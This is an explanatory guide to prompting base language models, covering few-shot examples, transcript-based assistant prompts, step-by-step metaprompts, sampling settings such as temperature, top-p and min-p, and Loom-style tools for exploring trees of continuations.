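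The same article reports a stranger sign from Janus, a pseudonymous alignment researcher who spent a lot of time with GPT-3. A character in a Victorian story might take out a cell phone, for example. Few ordinary stories contain such a mistake, so the model has to continue a text in which the phone might be deliberate, such as a dream or a simulation. The characters then begin to discuss what is wrong with their world. Each step is a reasonable prediction from the text above, though the result can look like self-awareness. A user who wanted an ordinary story can fix this by going back and deleting the phone, since arguing with the characters only adds more text about the inconsistency.

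A continuation can also end too soon, often because the prompt already looks complete. If the prompt's last paragraph sounds like a conclusion, for instance, the model may produce an end-of-text token or move on to reader comments and related links. A table of contents that lists five sections makes the model less likely to stop after the second. Ending the prompt partway through a sentence or just after the number of the next list item also makes an early ending less likely.

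### Documents that are hard to make plausible

Some useful texts are unlikely to follow anything a user can write. A large program with no bugs is one example, because nearly all real programs of that size have some, and describing the program as flawless does little to make a bug-free one more likely. A page titled "A complete cure for Alzheimer's disease" is more likely to sell supplements than to report a discovery. If the user adds the name of a respected journal and a date ten years from now, the page may look more like science fiction.

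A believable frame makes the right kind of text likely, but the text can still be wrong. The referee in the sleep study example could object, in professional prose, to a statistical test that the authors never used. A model can write in an expert's style without having the expert's knowledge, and real referees make mistakes too.

Users can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for smaller pieces. A single function with a clear description and a few tests is a common kind of text, and users can run the tests before adding the function to the prompt. But they then have to divide up the work and check each part.

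## Using worked examples and dialogue transcripts in the prompt

When a task is hard to describe or needs an unusual output format, a user can put solved examples in the prompt instead. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has none. The following prompt gives two translations and leaves the third to the model:

```
French: Le train part à midi.
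English: The train leaves at noon.

French: Ma sœur apprend le piano.
English: My sister is learning the piano.

French: Le musée ferme à six heures.
English:
```

The model's parameters stay the same throughout. The examples affect its predictions only because they are part of the text it continues.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made this method widely known. OpenAI's researchers usually gave the model 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in its 2,048-token context window. More examples usually improved the scores, and larger models often gained more from them. Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples mostly showed GPT-3 which familiar task to perform, whereas a common interpretation was that it learned the task from them.

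### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

Reynolds and McDonell tested their idea by having two GPT-3 models translate French into English. They compared OpenAI's prompt format with a bare colon format like the one above, and with a sentence saying that a "masterful French translator" was about to translate the phrase. The table gives the results for Curie, the larger of the two models, next to OpenAI's published scores. These are BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

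| Model and prompt | No examples | One | Ten | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 | – |
| Curie, colon format | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 | – |
| Curie, "masterful translator" | 32.9 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's test, 6.7 billion parameters | 15.5 | 31.6 | – | 36.4 |
| OpenAI's test, 13 billion parameters | 22.4 | 31.4 | – | 38.3 |

Curie did better in the colon format with no examples than in OpenAI's format with ten. Adding ten examples to the colon format made almost no difference, and adding one made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and concluded that the content of the example was leaking into the answer, as if the two sentences belonged to one story.

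In many of the failures in OpenAI's zero-shot format, the model didn't translate the sentence but continued with another French sentence, or with underscores like the blanks on a worksheet. A single example makes such continuations much less likely. OpenAI also worded the prompts differently, using a question when there were no examples and an equals sign after the sentence when there were some. Part of the gain from the first example may therefore have come from the new wording.

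This was only one task, and OpenAI's score of 38.3 with 64 examples is well above anything Reynolds and McDonell obtained. They assumed that Curie was OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model and that Babbage, the smaller model in the experiment, was the 6.7-billion one, but OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models it offered. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, compared benchmark scores and found that Curie matched the 6.7-billion-parameter model and Babbage matched the 1.3-billion one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, later confirmed Babbage's size more directly by working out from its outputs that its internal layers were 2,048 numbers wide, the same as in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and half the width of the 6.7-billion one. Curie's 33.3 should therefore probably be compared with 36.4, which reduces the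 gap from 5.0 points to 3.1.

A bigger problem is that *Cedille* (2022), a paper about a French language model, reports a lower score for Curie, 27.2, with a very similar zero-shot prompt. Differences in wording or scoring could explain this, but at 27.2 the colon format would no longer beat ten examples in OpenAI's format.

Later experiments give the idea better support. In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021), researchers had GPT-3 translate sentences without examples, then put those translations into the prompt as examples. Its French-to-English score rose from 25.5 to 31.8. GPT-3 wrote the examples itself, so they can't have taught it any new French. They probably made the task clearer. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a similar effect in a multilingual model. Without examples, the model often kept writing after the translation or used the wrong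 language. Both problems became much rarer with examples.

Examples can help even when their answers are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels did little harm in classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still showed the model what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and how to write the answer. The paper also suggests that few-shot prompting may fail when the model has not already learned how inputs relate to answers.

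*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognising a task from learning one. A model can recognise the task from the words alone if film reviews are labelled "positive" and "negative", but if the labels are meaningless symbols, it has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of review. Models got much better at learning as they grew larger and saw more examples, whereas recognition improved much less. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Reynolds and McDonell chose a very familiar task and fairly small models, so the models could learn little from the examples.

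### How quickly examples identify a task

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) reviews research that treats examples as evidence about a hidden task, including a 2021 account of few-shot prompting as a form of Bayesian inference. An idealised calculation shows how quickly such evidence can add up. Suppose that, before any examples, there is a probability of 0.3 that the document is a list of translation pairs. Suppose also that each example is ten times as likely in such a list as in any other document. After n examples, the odds in favour of a list are:

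odds = (0.3 / 0.7) × 10ⁿ

One example raises the probability of a list from 0.3 to 0.81, and two raise it to 0.98. A third adds less than 0.03. If examples only identified the task, a few would be enough. But the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.6 with one example to 36.4 with 64, which suggests that examples also do something else, such as showing the style of translation that scores well on the test.

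The same reasoning explains how content leaks from examples into the output. Suppose a general list of translations starts out 20 times as likely as a phrasebook for museum visitors, but a sentence about museums is ten times as likely in the phrasebook as in the list. After two such sentences, the phrasebook is five times as likely as the list (10² / 20 = 5). If the user asks for more sentence pairs, most will probably be about museums. Further examples about museums would make the skew worse.

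### Choosing and arranging the examples

Examples should therefore vary in subject, length and answer, and share only the task. They don't have to resemble the new item. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that on several tasks, including naming capital cities and judging film reviews, models recognised the task without any similar examples. Examples with similar wording can even mislead the model. "I adore this show despite its lack of originality" shares most of its words with "I despise this show for its lack of originality", but the correct labels are opposite.

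Some models copy answers from nearby examples. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts in which copying and following the rule led to different answers. About a third favored the copied answer. Most of the others followed the rule, and models that favored the rule tended to be more accurate. A user can check for copying by reordering the examples and seeing whether the answer changes. Mixing the answers also helps, because four "positive" labels in a row in a sentiment prompt make a fifth look likely whatever the review contains.

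The best number of examples depends on the task. OpenAI's researchers tried several numbers on practice items and used the best one for the final test. For a familiar task, a clear zero-shot format is worth trying first. Three to five varied examples are a better next step than one, because a single example doesn't show which of its features matter.

Separators show where one example ends and the next begins. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses a tab between input and output and a line break between examples, while OpenAI used one or two line breaks. If the passages are several paragraphs long, the separator has to be something that never occurs inside them, such as a line of hash marks. The user can then tell the program to stop when the model writes that line. Reynolds and McDonell also suggest adding context that makes clear that the examples are independent. The translation prompt,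 for example, could start with a line saying that the sentences come from different books.

Random labels did little harm in classification, but for open-ended questions the example answers need to match their questions. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B six example questions, each followed by the answer to a different one. They tested the model on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations in which another model scores the replies from 1 to 10. The average score for the first replies was 2.1, compared with 7.8 when the example answers matched their questions and 6.3 with no examples.

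### Making an assistant out of a transcript

The examples can also be whole conversations. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes an early Anthropic assistant that was prompted with fourteen of them. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations, about 4,600 words in all, without testing or refining them. In each one, a person talks to a polite, helpful and accurate AI assistant. A program adds the user's message to the end, and the base model continues the transcript with the assistant's reply. The model would then write the person's next message too, so the program stops it at the label for the human speaker. Researchers who want a simulated user let it continue.

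None of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Even so, the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and the prompt improved their scores on tests of harmlessness. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the "personality" that the prompt gave the model, an effect similar to specification by proxy.

The prompt worked better with larger models. On programming tests, it lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Human raters seemed to like the replies less when the researchers cut the prompt to one conversation. Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits, because the model imitates an honest assistant from its training text without necessarily being honest about itself. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight.

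Such a long prompt also takes up more than half of the models' 8,192-token context window. To avoid this, the researchers trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt. For a prompt C and other text X, training reduces

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

which measures how far the copy's predictions, p_θ, differ from those of the original model with the prompt, p₀. They called this context distillation. Ordinary training on the prompt has a different effect. A model whose prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next, but a model trained on that list does not expect a new text to begin with 64. Raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled copy in about 53% of comparisons. The copy is no longer a base model, since its parameters have changed.

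Later work used much shorter prompts. The one in Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, has only 1,011 tokens. It starts with a description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three questions with carefully styled answers. Each answer opens warmly, gives details, often as a numbered list, and ends with a short summary. One question asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives. The researchers then had OpenAI's models rate the replies to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

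| Base model | Question in a template, no examples | Three examples | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A different set of three examples gave Mistral almost the same score, 4.64. Using eight examples hardly changed the scores overall. The prompted models remained weak at programming and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need post-training.

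"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" argues that post-training mostly changes a model's style. It compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. At 77.7% of positions, the token the chat model chose was also the base model's most likely token. The differences were mostly in greetings, linking words and safety warnings. However, the base model was given everything the chat model had written up to each position, so it might have written a very different answer by itself.

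Zhao and colleagues tested the three-example prompt on more models and found that it usually fell short of post-training. On MT-Bench, the post-trained version averaged higher in all nine pairs they compared. The gap was wider on the second question of each conversation, which follows up on the first. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first question and 5.04 on the second, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the chat version.

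This may be partly because none of the three examples includes a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to the examples, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.3 to 6.4, but a Mistral model's rose by only 0.1. Adding more high-quality examples improved answers to first questions, but the gains levelled off at between 10 and 30 examples. The written description of a good assistant had little effect. The best approach for someone using a base model is therefore to write a few excellent sample answers and include at least one conversation with a follow-up question.

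Sampling settings also account for some of the prompt's success. With the settings Lin and colleagues used, the Mistral base model scored 6.6 on first questions without examples and 7.0 with three.

### Asking for steps, and letting the model plan

A model that has to give its answer in the first token after a question must work it out in a single pass through its network. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each later pass can use them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a user can prompt for these steps with worked examples or with an instruction alone, which is often called chain-of-thought prompting. The "Okay" opening that Wang and colleagues tested is an even shorter cue. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

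Reynolds and McDonell used metaprompts, which are general phrases that lead the model to write its own instructions for a particular problem. One example is "This problem asks us to", which the model has to complete with a description of what the problem requires. Another is "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

They added the second phrase to the directions for an analogy test, which asks for the pair of words whose relationship is most like that of a given pair. GPT-3 wrote a sensible plan in four steps:

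1. Identify the relationship between the two words in the original pair.
2. Identify the relationship in each of the five answer choices.
3. Choose the pair with the most similar relationship.
4. If the answer is unclear, eliminate the choices that do not fit.

The same phrase failed on a simple calculation. The problem was to find f(f(3)), given f(x) = x*x. The correct answer is 81, since f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. GPT-3 wrote that f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27. It then correctly found that f(3) is 9, but still answered 27.

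Reynolds and McDonell warn that once a text contains a verdict, later reasoning tends only to justify it. They recommend wording that delays the verdict, such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices". A program reading the output then has to find the answer at the end of a text of unpredictable length. To do this, their program checked after each token how likely the model was to write "Thus, the correct answer is" next. When that probability peaked, the program inserted the phrase and let the model finish the sentence.

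A metaprompt can also let the model choose the expert. One such prompt was a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. Asked how humankind should make sure that advanced AI is aligned, the machine chose Elon Musk. The narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, was surprised but asked Musk anyway. A poor choice at this stage affects the whole answer, so it is safer to generate the plan or the expert's name separately and correct it if necessary before the model continues.

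## Setting temperature and other sampling controls

After writing a prompt, users have to decide how the program will choose tokens from the model's probabilities. The same prompt can produce one sentence repeated endlessly under some settings and nonsense under others, so users can easily blame the prompt for a problem the settings caused.

### From scores to a token

The program converts the model's scores, or logits, into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

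p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

To draw a token at temperature 1, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1. It chooses A if the number is below 0.67, B if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and C otherwise.

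A temperature of 1 keeps the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already likely, and higher ones even out the differences, but the tokens' ranking by probability stays the same. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Most programs therefore treat a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding, which always takes that token.

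Temperature works on one token at a time, so a low temperature doesn't necessarily favour the most probable passage. Suppose a sentence starts with "The" with probability 0.6 or "Anna" with probability 0.4. "The" has ten equally likely continuations, and "Anna" has only one. The "Anna" sentence is the most probable, at 0.4 compared with 0.06 for each of the others, but greedy decoding starts with "The" and misses it. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the "Anna" sentence falls to 0.31, whereas applying the same temperature to whole sentences would raise it to 0.82. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models choose numbers, makes the same point about numbers that take up several tokens. Finding their probabilities at a new temperature requires redoing the calculation at every position.

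### Removing unlikely tokens

Programs can also truncate the distribution, which means removing the less likely tokens and rescaling the rest so that they add up to one. There are three common rules, shown here for the example at temperature 1:

- **Top-k** keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, it keeps A and B, whose probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27.
- **Top-p**, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, A is not enough by itself, but A and B together reach 0.91, so C is removed.
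- **Min-p** keeps every token that is at least a certain fraction as likely as the top one. At 0.1, the threshold is 0.067 and all three tokens stay. At 0.2, it is 0.13 and C is removed.

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens in every context. A limit of 40 is far too high after "The capital of the United States is", but it may exclude hundreds of good options after "She opened the box and found a". Top-p and min-p vary the number of tokens according to the model's probabilities.

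The result also depends on whether the program applies the temperature before or after truncation. If it applies a temperature of 2 first, the probabilities of A and B add up to only 0.81, so top-p at 0.9 keeps C, which has a 19% chance. If it truncates first, top-p removes C, and the temperature changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.62 and 0.38.

### Why greedy text loops

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) and compared it with older methods. They gave GPT-2 Large, a small predecessor of GPT-3, the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means the model was on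 average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |
| Top-k 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Top-k 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 22.7 | 0.2% |

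Greedy text loops because repetition makes further repetition more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of nearly every phrase they tested, including random ones, rose each time the phrase appeared. Once the next token of the loop is always the most likely one, greedy decoding can't leave it, though random sampling usually can. If each token of a ten-token phrase has an 80% chance of being repeated, the whole phrase recurs only 11% of the time. But if the loop goes on long enough for these chances to approach 100%, sampling gets stuck too.

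Human writing is also much less predictable than text produced by greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious. Even without this tendency, text made up entirely of the most likely choices would be unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but 100 real tosses would almost never come out that way.

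### Why long samples go off course

Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation has the opposite problem. The text it produced had almost twice the perplexity of human text, and one continuation of a news story about stranded whales mentioned the migration of the "umidauda", apparently a bird that GPT-2 had made up. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens whose probabilities are each tiny but add up to too much.

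A small risk at each token adds up over a long text. If the chance of drawing an unsuitable token is 0.5%, a five-token answer will contain one about 2.5% of the time, a 200-token passage 63% of the time, and a 1,000-token passage almost always. The model then continues a text that contains the mistake, which makes other strange tokens more likely. This explanation fits a finding in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) that a model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, starts at about the right level but rises as the generated text gets longer.

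Truncation helps by removing the tail of unlikely tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that removing all tokens below some probability can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur at that point. This guarantee is modest because a possible word can still be a bad choice. Truncation also removes rare words that would have been fine.

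In the GPT-2 experiments, top-p scored highest, at 0.97, on a measure that combines human ratings with a statistical test of variety. Top-k with a generous fixed limit (k = 640) scored 0.94, and sampling without truncation scored 0.67. The researchers had to mix some of the original distribution back into the truncated ones before scoring them, because the measure heavily penalises methods that give any human text zero probability.

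### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p for using high temperatures without getting nonsense. In one example, the model completes a sentence that explains a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the model gave "light" a probability of 98%. At temperature 3, this fell to 34%. Top-p raised it only to 38% because it kept many unsuitable words, while min-p removed everything except "light" and "sunlight" and raised it to 81%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend min-p values between 0.05 and 0.1.

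In their tests with Mistral 7B, min-p scored far higher than top-p at high temperatures. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, min-p scored 18.4% at a temperature of 1.5, while top-p scored 0.7%. Both scored about 36% at 0.7, so the higher temperature halved accuracy even with min-p. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, min-p scored 26% at a temperature of 2 and top-p scored 6%, but guessing would score 25%.

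*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined this evidence and concluded that it did not show min-p to be better. The original report left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling without truncation. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with the other two methods in 12 statistical tests, and only one difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

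Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores, which also show how noisy the ratings were. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation appears twice with the same settings, but with quality scores of 7.55 and 7.96 out of 10. Min-p's largest lead over untruncated sampling at that temperature was 0.06. Participants read only three stories for each setting.

Schaeffer and colleagues also compared four sampling methods on GSM8K, using base and post-trained versions of nine models at 31 temperatures. Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score partly by luck, so they compared best scores after trying the same number of settings for each method. Min-p did about as well as the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, it did better on two of 12 models. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of method matters little for base models if the user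 tunes the settings, although it covers only school mathematics and models with up to nine billion parameters.

There is less evidence for newer methods on base models. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports higher GSM8K scores for its method than for min-p and top-p, with the largest gains at a temperature of 2. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) tests another method on three chat models at temperatures from 1 to 2. Both papers compare methods at the same temperature, so a method that scores best at 2 may still not beat the others' scores at lower temperatures.

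### Which settings to use

| Purpose | Settings | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out how often a model produces something | Temperature 1, no truncation | Long samples may become incoherent |
| Readable prose or dialogue | Temperature 0.8 to 1, with top-p 0.9 to 0.95 or min-p 0.05 to 0.1 | Rare continuations disappear |
| Short answers that others can reproduce | Greedy decoding | Loops, and no sign of the alternatives |

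*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* calls the distribution at temperature 1 without truncation the "model prior". Sampling from it is the right choice for studying what a model tends to do, because other settings can hide rare behaviour completely. Suppose a model's reply can start with only two tokens, one that begins a threat (5% probability) and one that begins a polite reply (95%). At a temperature of 0.5, the threat appears about once in 360 samples instead of once in 20, and with top-p at 0.9 it never appears.

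Greedy decoding has a similar problem. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49% answers "yes" every time and seems certain. Greedy decoding is also not perfectly repeatable, because small rounding differences between computers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

For prose, it makes sense to start with one truncation rule and adjust one setting at a time. If the text loops, the temperature may be too low or the truncation too strict. If it contains invented words or sudden changes of subject, stricter truncation should help. Many programs also offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It can stop loops, but it also penalises names and ordinary words that the text needs to repeat.

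### Comparing models with different settings

Developers recommend different settings for different models, so a comparison has to use either the same settings for all of them or each model's recommended settings. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a collection of machine-written text, uses the recommended settings: a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and a temperature of 1 without truncation for DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek's texts are more varied, the settings may be part of the reason.

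Using the same settings for every model can also make a base model's output less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares all its Olmo 3 models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended settings for the base model are temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. When the researchers ran the base model both ways, the shared settings reduced variety in meaning by 11% and variety in wording by 18% on average. Variety in meaning fell by about a third on one set of programming problems but rose by 10% on one set of news summaries, possibly because top-p 0.7 removes many more tokens than top-p 0.95.

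These changes are small compared with the 62% of variety in meaning that the reasoning version lost in its first stage of post-training, so the settings can't explain that loss. A difference of 10% between two models would be much harder to interpret. Running both models under both sets of settings is an easy check. However, no temperature makes a chat model equivalent to its base model, and West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that raising the temperature does not undo mode collapse.

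The recommended top-p of 0.7 is also unsuitable for measuring what Olmo 3 Base tends to do, because it can remove up to 30% of the probability at each token. A researcher measuring those tendencies should turn top-p off.

### What to report with a sample

A sample is hard to interpret without its settings, and a setting left at its default may still be on, because some programs load default values that come with the model. A report should give the temperature and every truncation rule, including those that were off. If the temperature was not 1, it should also say whether the program applied temperature or truncation first. It should list any repetition penalty and, if the software allows it, the random seed, a number that lets others repeat the same draws.

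The length limit matters more for base models, which often don't stop by themselves. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) set a generous limit of 4,000 tokens. Post-trained models almost never reached it, but base models did in up to 4.3% of samples. A shorter limit would cut off more samples, which could affect any measure that depends on length or on how a text ends.

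Finally, readers need to know how the researcher chose the samples shown. The most striking of 200 continuations says little about what the model usually writes. A complete record might look like this:

```
Model: Olmo 3 32B Base, 16-bit weights
Temperature 1; top-k, top-p and min-p off
Repetition penalty off; random seed 7
Limit of 400 tokens; stop at a line of hash marks
500 samples, of which 31 reached the limit
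Examples shown: the first five, unedited
```

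## Exploring many continuations with Loom and similar tools

Each run of a prompt shows one of the many continuations the model could have written, and people who judge a prompt by one run often misjudge it. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users stopped improving a prompt after it worked once, or gave up on a promising one after it failed once.

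Suppose prompt A produces the kind of text a user wants 60% of the time and prompt B 40%. If the user samples each prompt once, there is a 48% chance that both succeed or both fail, making them look equally good, and a 16% chance that only B succeeds. With ten samples of each, A has more successes than B about 76% of the time and fewer about 13% of the time.

Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who use language models. One had asked her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT to find rare behaviours. Many of the others sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, but found long blocks of text overwhelming.

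A loom makes this easier by showing the continuations of a text as a tree, where the user can branch and backtrack. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, Janus first explored GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, an early app built on the model, and made the original Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3.

### A session from prompt to saved tree

The referee's report on the sleep study makes a good starting text. It ends with "for three reasons" and the number 1, so the model has to supply an objection. A session might go like this:

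1. Enter the prompt and choose the settings. A temperature of 1 and a limit of about 60 tokens should give roughly one objection at a time.
2. Generate eight continuations from the end of the prompt. In the original Loom, pressing G generates them.
3. Read all eight before choosing one. Perhaps five object that the participants rated their own sleep, two that nobody took a placebo, and one lists spelling mistakes. This gives only a rough idea of the proportions. After five out of eight, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.
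4. Branch where the continuations diverge. If two of them agree for twenty words and then differ, split the text at that word and generate more from there.
5. Edit what is wrong. If the referee criticises a statistical test that the authors never used, correct this before the model builds on it. Loom can save the edited version next to the original instead of overwriting it.
6. Backtrack when a branch goes badly. If the second objection only repeats the first, return to the end of the first and try another continuation.
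7. Save the whole tree, including the branches that led nowhere.

After a few minutes, part of the tree might look like this:

```
... for three reasons.  1.
|-- The participants rated their own sleep, so ...
|   |-- 2. Self-reported sleep is unreliable ...   (repeats 1)
|   |-- 2. The Cox model assumes ...               (invented test)
|   |-- 2. The t-test assumes ...                  (edited copy)
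|-- No group received a placebo, so ...
|-- Line 14: "recieved" should be "received" ...   (wrong genre)
```

Trees grow too fast for anyone to explore fully. With three continuations at every point, a tree five levels deep contains 363 passages. A user who follows only one branch reads three continuations at each level, or 15 in total. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) discuss adaptive branching, which places branches where the continuations really differ instead of at fixed intervals.

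The texts in a tree are also not independent samples. If a user generates eight openings and then eight continuations of each, the tree contains 64 complete texts but only eight openings. A theme shared by the eight texts under one opening may come entirely from that opening.

### Drawing probabilities as blocks

The original Loom can also plot the model's probabilities without sampling any text. In this "block multiverse" view, each block stands for a token and each column for a position in the text. A block's height is the probability that the model writes the whole path up to and including that token.

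Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the next token, and "study" a probability of 0.5 after "The". The block for "The" fills 60% of the first column. Next to it, the block for "study" fills 30% of the second, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Long paths soon become too thin to see, so the user can click on a block to enlarge it to full height. Enlarging the "study" block divides all the probabilities inside it by 0.3, which gives their values given that the text starts with "The study".

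According to the project page, socketteer's *loom*, the user clicks "Wavefunction" to open the view, writes a prompt, and clicks "Propagate" to draw the blocks. They can also enter a real continuation, such as the next sentence of a published review, and Loom colours its path black. A thin black block marks a place where the real author wrote text that the model had assigned a low probability.

The view is good for seeing how a text could continue, including options that eight samples would probably miss. But it divides probability by wording, while readers usually care about meaning. "No placebo group", "lacks a placebo arm" and "without a control" appear as three thin paths, even though together they may be the most likely objection.

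### The multiverse idea and an objection to it

Reynolds and McDonell describe language models as multiverse generators. They compare the text so far to the present state of a world, the model to that world's laws of physics, and each continuation to a possible future. They apply the same idea to human imagination, since people who read or write fiction also think about what else could happen. *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a short post recommending Janus's essay on the subject, calls the analogy a "playful metaphysical frame" and says it partly inspired Loom.

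Critics can object that the description fits any system with many possible moves. A chess engine scores the available moves, a softmax could turn the scores into probabilities, and following every move would produce an enormous tree. Few people would find a chess multiverse profound, so the idea may appeal mainly because people readily find meaning in text.

The objection is right about the tree, but Reynolds and McDonell draw a distinction that partly answers it. A situation has dynamic multiplicity when it can develop in several ways, as a chess game can, and interpretational multiplicity when the situation itself is open to several readings. Both chess players can see the whole board, whereas a text leaves most of its situation unstated. After "She read the letter twice and sat down", one branch may reveal a death and another an inheritance, so the branches differ in what the letter already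 said as well as in what happens next. Someone writing a prompt can use the branches to see which readings it still allows.

Poker weakens this reply, because the players cannot see each other's cards and a program that solves poker hands has to consider all the hands they might hold. But those hands form a fixed list, and there is no such list for what a text leaves open, so the difference is one of degree. The multiverse idea is a good reason to look at more than one branch, but it is not evidence about what happens inside a model.

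### Programs available now

The original Loom has the most tools for working on a tree. Users can bookmark passages, move branches, and combine trees. They can also attach text to a passage for the model to read without showing it in the story. Loom runs on the user's computer and can use a model stored there. socketteer warns that the program is unstable and poorly documented, and has published no packaged releases. The instructions for local models use the base version of Llama 3 8B, so someone updated them in 2024 or later.

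A plugin by cosmicoptima adds the same method to Obsidian, a note-taking program. According to *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, pressing Ctrl+Space generates several continuations from the cursor, and the tree appears in a sidebar. The plugin is meant to be easier to use than the original Loom. SourcePulse's *loom by cosmicoptima* lists OpenAI and Cohere among the services the plugin can connect to. However, OpenAI has retired the base model davinci-002, and users now need a service that still offers a base model.

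By May 2026, deepfates had turned an earlier program called loompad into textile, which works in a browser or on a phone. The layout imitates a Game Boy. Up and down move along a branch, and left and right switch between alternatives. As deepfates explains in *textile*, the user can generate a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a page at a time. In "auto-loom" mode, a model also picks which branch to continue, for up to 25 rounds. The program gets its models through OpenRouter, which offers many chat models, so the user has to check that the chosen one is a base model. Tapestry Loom is a similar program for people who work with base models.

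All of these are small projects, so before starting long work in one, it is worth checking when its code last changed and whether it can export a complete tree.

Academic researchers have built related tools for other purposes. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) displays the tree produced by beam search, a method that keeps only the few most likely sequences at each step. The program, which used GPT-2 and BLOOM, shows token probabilities and can put the trees for two slightly different prompts side by side, for example to look for gender bias. Because beam search favors the most probable text, its tree can leave out much of what the model would usually write when sampled at random.

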